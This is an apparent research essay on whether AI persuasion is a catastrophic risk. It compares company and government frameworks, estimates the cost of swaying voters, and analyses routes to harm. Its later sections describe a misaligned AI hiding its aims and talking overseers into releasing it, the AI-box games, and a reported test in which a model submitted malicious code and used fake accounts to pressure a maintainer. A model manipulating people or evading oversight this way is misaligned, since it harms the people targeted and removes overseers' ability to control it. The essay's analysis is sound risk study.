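The list does not include persuasion, but two of its items cover some forms of it. Under the law, theft includes "theft by false pretense", which is essentially fraud. A model that ran a scam on its own and took $1,000 from each of a million people would reach the $1 billion threshold if the courts treated the whole scheme as one incident. A model that talked an employee into letting it escape would be evading control, but the escape would also have to threaten deaths or losses on the required scale.

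If a criminal gang used the model as a closely supervised tool in the same scam, the harm would fall outside the definition, even though the victims would lose just as much. Propaganda also falls outside it, whoever runs it, unless it leads to one of the listed acts. California's definition therefore covers some fraud but no election interference, while the European Code focuses mainly on influence over populations and powerful people.

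### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises the evidence for governments and sets no thresholds. It lists "influence and manipulation" among the malicious uses of AI, along with cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The report found that AI could change people's beliefs in experiments, and that real-world manipulation with AI had been documented but was not yet widespread. It discusses people's growing dependence on AI separately, as a risk to human autonomy.

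The report came out in February 2026, four months before the trial against debaters and canvassers. That trial strengthens the experimental evidence but adds no evidence of real-world harm, so the distinction between the two still holds.

### Who counts persuasion as catastrophic

| Policy or law | Does it count persuasion as catastrophic? | Test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2023 | Yes | As persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" |
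| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | No | Five criteria, all of which a risk must meet |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Yes, as a systemic risk | No tiers yet; monitoring after release |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | Yes, provisionally | Large, systematic changes in belief and behaviour where stakes are high, with severe harm a reasonable result |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2 | Undecided | None |
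| EU Code of Practice | Yes, as a systemic risk | Strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs among large populations or powerful decision-makers |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Not a rule about catastrophes | Banned techniques that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm |
| California's SB 53 | Only some fraud and escapes from control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion lost, in one incident |

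## How persuasion could lead to catastrophe, and how strong each route is

The policies differ partly because they were written with different disasters in mind, from swayed elections to models that escape control. Swinging an election requires shifting many people's opinions slightly, while a model might escape by persuading a single engineer to break one rule. A model could therefore be dangerous in one of these ways and harmless in the other.

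Most of the fears fall into four groups: mass changes of opinion, power for whoever controls the models, manipulation of a few key people, and a misaligned AI that wins over its overseers.

### Changing the opinions of a whole population

For mass persuasion to end in catastrophe, four things have to happen:

1. Someone gets a large share of the public to talk to a persuasive model.
2. The conversations change people's opinions.
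3. The changes last until an election or some other decision.
4. That decision leads to severe harm that people cannot undo.

For the second and third steps, the 2026 trial comparing AI with debaters and canvassers found an effect of 12.9 points at first and 1.9 points five to ten months later. Suppose one voter in ten has one such conversation.

- Change in the average attitude at first: 10% × 12.9 = 1.3 points
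- Change months later: 10% × 1.9 = 0.2 points

These are points on an attitude scale, not percentages of the vote. A rival who reached another tenth of the voters with an equally good model would cancel the change.

Small shifts can still decide an election if they come at the right time. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the voter experiments, notes that modest effects matter a great deal in close races. Joe Biden won the 2020 American election by about 43,000 votes combined in the three closest states he carried. AI can already persuade people well enough for this route, at least in typed conversation.

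#### The cost of getting people to talk

Getting voters into a conversation is much harder. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost of persuading a voter by chatbot and by video. In the first experiment, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points remained five weeks later. A second experiment, with a newer Claude model and real campaign advertisements, found no consistent advantage for the chatbot.

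The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. They divided the cost of reaching each person by the lasting effect to estimate the cost of persuading one voter.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
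| Chatbot, advertised on Meta with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid participants on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper, but the assumptions favour it. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would survive outside an experiment, and used the lowest answer, 1%. They left the chatbot's effect at its full experimental size, although they found that people recruited through Prolific engaged differently with the chatbot from people recruited through Meta. The median expert thought 14% of the video's effect would survive. With that figure, the video is far cheaper than any of the chatbots:

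- Lasting effect of the video: 5 × 14% = 0.7 points
- Cost per persuaded voter: $0.05 ÷ 0.007 = about $7

The chatbot was also hard to scale up. Even with the $1 reward, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement sent the chatbot at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would win about 57,000 votes. In an election with 150 million voters, reaching one in ten would take 15 million conversations.

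- People who would have to see the advertisement: 15,000,000 ÷ (73 ÷ 8,253) = 1.7 billion

That is about five times the population of the United States. By this calculation, a model can be persuasive and still be far from able to persuade an electorate, although a campaign could show people the advertisement repeatedly or find a better way to recruit them.

Ben Tappin, who worked on the 2026 trial, makes a more general version of this point in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. The AI in the 2026 trial was not quite twice as persuasive as professional canvassers. By Tappin's reasoning, a mediocre message that reaches a huge audience would usually have a larger total effect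 than a highly persuasive chatbot that few people use.

Brendan Nyhan, Jennifer Pan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026). They expect that most people will keep consuming little political news and that lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* adds that tailoring political messages with AI has had limited success. People may also resent attempts to persuade them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports that Americans and Britons judge political outreach more harshly when it tries to persuade and when it uses AI.

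#### Whether repeated contact adds up

The best objection to these calculations is that they assume a single conversation with a chatbot the person doesn't already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so a chatbot company that wanted to influence its users would not need to advertise to reach them. Repeated conversations might also renew the effect before it faded.

In the Levers study, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. If people had one conversation a month, each conversation added the full 12.9 points and 40% of the accumulated change always survived to the next month, the total would level off:

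- Long-run effect just after a conversation: 12.9 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 21.5 points

This is generous, because the tenth conversation about a policy will probably contain fewer new arguments than the first. Research on partisan news supports that doubt. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) describes one earlier experiment in which a second exposure added less than the first, and another in which repetition added nothing. Baum and colleagues also tried to measure how effects build up, starting with 7,393 people, and concluded that a reliable test would need an unrealistic number of participants.

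A test with chatbots should be more feasible, because a conversation persuades people much more than a short article does, and an experiment needs only a quarter as many participants when the effect is twice as large. The closest test so far, Kalla's eight-week field experiment, found almost no effect, but its chatbot could argue only when one policy came up. A companion chatbot that someone talks to every evening would have far more opportunities to persuade them.

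In 2021, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described a scenario in which a user might bond emotionally with such a companion over some months, until it influenced their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner does. Whoever ran the companion would choose which opinions it promoted. Barnes thought this more plausible than a machine that could persuade a wary stranger in one conversation, because people easily swayed by untrusted strangers would have fared badly throughout human evolution.

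Even if mass persuasion succeeds, the fourth step still has to happen. Voters can usually remove a government they were misled into choosing. To cause severe harm on OpenAI's scale, that government would have to do something like start a major war or abolish elections, and many people besides the voters would have to go along with it. Mass persuasion is a serious threat to fair elections, but on its own it is a weak route to catastrophe.

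### Power for whoever controls the models

Persuasive AI could also change who has influence without much changing what the average person believes. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. In the first, those who already have the most resources, such as large companies and states, get the best models, which help them defeat rivals who have better arguments but less money.

This route is weaker because persuasive ability spreads easily, as Hackenburg and colleagues showed with a small open model in the Levers study. Cheap persuasion could equally help a small charity or local activists who could never have afforded professional canvassers.

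This objection doesn't apply to the second way, which works even when everyone has equal access. Suppose both sides in a referendum use the same company's model. The company decides which positions the model will argue for and how well, so it could give one side stronger evidence than the other, and neither campaign could easily detect this. An imbalance can also arise by accident, as it did in the accuracy of the models that Lin and colleagues tested.

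Competition limits this power too. A campaign that distrusts one company's model can switch to another company's, or to an open model. The danger is greatest where a government controls which models its citizens may use, because they can't switch. Nyhan and colleagues expect state control over AI development to be one of the technology's larger political effects, since a regime could build its preferred version of events into the models. Such a government would probably also control broadcasting and the police, so it is hard to say how much the AI would add.

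Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later wrote scenarios about advanced AI, made an early version of this argument in 2020. He imagined several "persuasion tools", including chatbots, systems that choose what people read, and "coaches" that tell a human persuader what to say next. Movements would use them to persuade outsiders and keep their own members loyal. Since the best tools would be unevenly distributed, he expected fewer, stronger ideologies that were harder to dislodge. He suggested the printing press and radio as precedents, because some historians link them to Europe's religious wars and to twentieth-century totalitarianism.

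*Polarization by Design* (2025) uses a mathematical model to explore a related possibility, in which a ruling elite needs majority support for its policies and can pay to change what the public wants. Whenever the elite in the model chooses to intervene, it pushes opinion towards an even split or leaves it no less divided, and cheaper persuasion speeds this up. A divided public is useful to the elite because a small push can later tip the majority either way. This result follows from the model's assumptions, so it is a reason to watch for this behaviour rather than evidence that anyone is doing it.

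This route requires a lasting advantage over everyone else, but not superhuman skill in a single conversation. It is slower than the others, but the harm could be harder to reverse because the people who would have to reverse it would be getting their information from those in power. No existing experiment measures how close any company or government is to having such an advantage.

### Manipulating a few key people

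An attacker who needs one particular person's help has to persuade only that person, not the public. The attacker finds someone with access to money, a computer system or a laboratory, and uses an invented but believable reason to get that person to do one thing.

Criminals already use AI to impersonate people. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which fraudsters used AI to imitate the company's finance chief and other colleagues. The loss was large for one company but far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

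- Thefts of this size needed to cause $200 billion in losses: 200,000,000,000 ÷ 25,000,000 = 8,000

Fraud would reach that scale only if criminals could repeat it thousands of times before banks and companies changed their procedures. The Arup fraud also depended on impersonation. The employee apparently believed the instructions came from real colleagues, so skill in argument may have mattered little.

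Persuading one person could do more damage if that person controlled something more dangerous than money. Between 2021 and 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan gained the trust of the volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a compression tool found in many Linux systems. Other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and urged the volunteer to accept help. Jia Tan eventually became a maintainer and inserted a hidden entry point that could have given an attacker access to a vast number of servers. A Microsoft engineer discovered the entry point after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual.

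Nobody has shown that AI played any part in that attack. It took more than two years of patient work on one target, and a model could do that kind of work cheaply against hundreds of targets at once.

This route usually fails where one person's agreement is not enough. A bank can call the customer back on a known number before it moves money, and a laboratory can require two signatures. But many organisations have no such rule, or skip it when someone senior is in a hurry, and important software often depends on a single tired volunteer.

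Senior people can also overrule the safeguards. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on an AI safety forum, argues that the leaders of AI companies would be the first and most obvious targets, because they already expect AI to turn out well and, like anyone else, tend to think highly of what they have built. The essay does not test this, and a chief executive who ordered staff to remove a model's safeguards would have to explain the order to engineers, a board and perhaps a regulator. Still, a leader who already trusted the model might need little persuading.

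Human attackers have completed every step of this route, so the evidence that each step can happen is stronger than for the other three routes. Whether the result is a catastrophe depends on what the target controls.

### A misaligned AI that wins over its overseers

Here the model itself is the manipulator. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed "social manipulation" among six abilities that could give an AI a decisive advantage. An AI with this ability could recruit human supporters, or talk the people guarding it into letting it out. The argument has several steps:

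1. A model has aims that its developers did not intend, and hides them.
2. It identifies someone whose decision would help it.
3. It persuades that person, or earns enough trust that they stop checking.
4. The person gives it access, ignores a warning or copies it to an outside computer.
5. The model uses its freedom to cause severe harm.

#### The AI-box games

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, tested the third and fourth steps with a game in 2002. He played an AI confined to a computer, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper. They typed to each other for at least two hours. The gatekeeper had to keep talking but could win by refusing to release the AI, and Yudkowsky could not offer anything of real value in return. Each volunteer had said beforehand that no AI could persuade them.

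Yudkowsky won the first two games. He then played three more for larger stakes, winning one and losing two, and stopped. He never published the transcripts, so nobody can check what persuaded the gatekeepers.

Three wins out of five show that a clever person can sometimes talk a confident volunteer out of a decision that should have been easy to keep, but not how often an AI would succeed with an engineer who might lose a job or go to prison. The gatekeepers were also enthusiasts for the subject and knew that nothing would really escape. On the other hand, Yudkowsky had only human ability and a few hours, while a deployed model could talk to its overseers every working day.

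#### Sympathy and pressure

A model may win a human ally without planning to. In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA, one of the company's chatbots, was sentient. He published conversations with it and said he had invited a lawyer to speak with it. Google said his claims were unfounded and dismissed him for breaking its confidentiality rules. LaMDA was much weaker than current models, and there is no evidence that it was pursuing any aim, yet Lemoine took professional risks on its behalf. He was one of many people who worked with the system, but an AI looking for help might need to persuade only one person.

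Models have also pressured people without being told to persuade them. During a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. The incident shows that a model can manipulate people as a means to another end, with a tactic much like the one used against XZ Utils. It is not evidence of a hidden long-term aim, because the model was trying to complete a task it had been given.

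#### Trust earned through good work

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, another forum essay, argues that a very capable AI would usually be right, so following its advice would be in people's interest. The danger is that people might not notice the rare piece of advice that was subtly wrong, or might not pursue their doubts when everything rewarded them for moving on. The essay therefore considers it a mistake to picture the danger as a salesman.

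A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* accepts the danger but objects to calling it persuasion, arguing that people would defer to the system because it is competent and that its persuasive skill would matter little. If the commenter is right, a test in which a model argues with volunteers measures the wrong thing. In a more relevant test, overseers would receive a long series of recommendations from a model that is nearly always right, with a few harmful ones planted among them, and researchers would count how many the overseers catch after a month of good results.

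Overseers have defences that voters lack. A company can keep the people who approve risky actions from talking to the model, and can have separate software check the model's work. These defences would be strong against an AI that relied on charm, but weaker if the company depended on the same model to write the checking software and explain the results.

The first and last steps, the model's aims and what it could do once free, are the most uncertain, and persuasion experiments can't settle either. But if a model had the aims and abilities this route requires, persuasion would not be much of a barrier, because the model could choose whom to persuade and when.

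### Whether the absence of a catastrophe is reassuring

A moderate position is that the experimental results are sound but don't justify alarm. Models now out-persuade debaters and professional canvassers, and no catastrophe has followed. On this view, AI does not become dangerous when it reaches expert-level persuasion, and policies should not treat that level as the threshold for danger.

The argument has some force. A prediction in 2023 that a chatbot more persuasive than world champions would quickly bring down governments would have been wrong. But little time has passed. The trial ended in May 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-4o, the oldest model in it, in May 2024. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that such models carry a 10% or a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. After two years without a catastrophe, they should still give the 10% figure a probability of about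 45%.

- Chance of two quiet years at 10% a year: 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%
- Chance of two quiet years at 0.1% a year: 0.999 × 0.999 = 99.8%
- New belief in the 10% figure: 81 ÷ (81 + 99.8) = 45%

Someone might think it equally likely that the annual risk of catastrophe is 10% or close to zero. After two years without a catastrophe, their belief in the 10% figure should fall only from 50% to 45%, though a risk that high would be intolerable. If the higher figure had been 90%, the same two years would have cut their belief in it from 50% to 1%. Two years without a catastrophe are therefore good evidence against a very high annual risk, but poor evidence against a risk of a few per cent a year.

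The models' use has also been limited. Campaigns have only begun to use them in conversations with voters, and no model is known to have made a sustained attempt to win over its overseers. Few people have seriously tried to misuse the models' persuasive ability, so it has not had much chance to cause harm.

A third reply is that far stronger ability could differ in kind. Suppose a dangerous action needs the approval of three people who decide independently. The chance that a model persuades all three depends on its chance with each:

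- 10% with each person: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%
- 50% with each person: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%
- 95% with each person: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 86%

A safeguard that almost always works against a good persuader would usually fail against an extraordinary one, so we could infer little about the danger from extraordinary persuaders from years of safety with good ones.

But nothing in the experiments suggests that models are approaching a 95% success rate with people who have good reason to refuse. Their lead over experts came mostly from writing faster and at greater length, and persuasiveness has grown slowly with model size. Barnes's evolutionary argument also makes near-total success with wary strangers seem unlikely. The possibility justifies continued testing, particularly with people who have something to lose, but not treating current models as if they already had this power.

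The moderate argument is therefore right that an AI beating experts at persuasion in a typed conversation is not, by itself, a sign of imminent catastrophe. But most of the routes never depended mainly on that skill. Fraud depends more on cost and impersonation, political power depends more on control of the models, and an AI's influence over its overseers depends more on trust.

### The case for AI as a normal technology

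The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly for calm in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as institutions learned to use them. They also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it, and expect most safety to come from controlling that power.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. It notes that participants in most persuasion tests lose nothing by being persuaded, and that where tests ask for a donation to charity, people often give without being manipulated.

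The AI's wins in the 2026 trial do not refute this prediction, because rating a policy or giving away part of a £1 bonus barely goes against anyone's interest. Nobody has fairly compared AI with professionals at getting people to do something plainly bad for them. Until someone does, the gap Narayanan and Kapoor identified will remain the biggest one between the experiments and the catastrophes.

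They also argue that the best defences are often outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, because the text may be identical. Email filters and payment checks can catch the fraud whichever model wrote the message, including open models that no company controls. The argument is strong in the case of fraud, where such defences already exist and institutions have years of practice.

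The prediction fits the overseer problem less well because it assumes that people can recognise when a request is against their interest. If an assistant has given someone good advice a thousand times, following its next piece of advice will seem to be in their interest even when it isn't. The argument also depends on companies limiting the power they give to AI, and competition may push them to give it more.

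### A catastrophe in itself or a way to make others worse

Unlike a pathogen, persuasion does not kill people directly. In almost every scenario, the severe harm comes from what someone does after being persuaded, such as moving money, opening a computer system or starting a war. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes influence over people as a "weak link or a critical juncture" in other risks, including theft of a model and loss of control over it.

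Kokotajlo called persuasion tools an existential risk factor, meaning something that makes a civilisation-ending disaster more likely without being one. He expected the tools to improve gradually and modestly weaken society's ability to reason together, but thought even this could matter if it happened just when people needed to agree on how to handle advanced AI. He gave a 5% chance that the problem was more important than misaligned AI. Barnes guessed that persuasion as a separate threat was about a tenth as large as misalignment, but that around a quarter of misalignment disasters would involve persuasion across society. These were rough personal estimates made before ChatGPT existed.

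Persuasion alone could most plausibly cause a catastrophe by leaving a society unable to correct its mistakes. If a government or an AI could keep a population from ever wanting to change course, the loss could be permanent even if nobody died. That would require controlling most of what people read and hear for many years. Evidence that changes in opinion fade and that corrections work suggests current models are far from providing that control.

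For present purposes, persuasion is better treated mainly as something that makes other dangers worse, and this affects how companies should test for it. An average change of opinion about farm subsidies fits OpenAI's criteria for catastrophic risks badly. But a test for biological danger could include whether a model can talk a supplier into filling a suspicious order, and a test for cyberattacks could include whether it can get a password from a trained employee. Both would check whether the model can use persuasion to complete a step toward a severe harm that the company already tracks.
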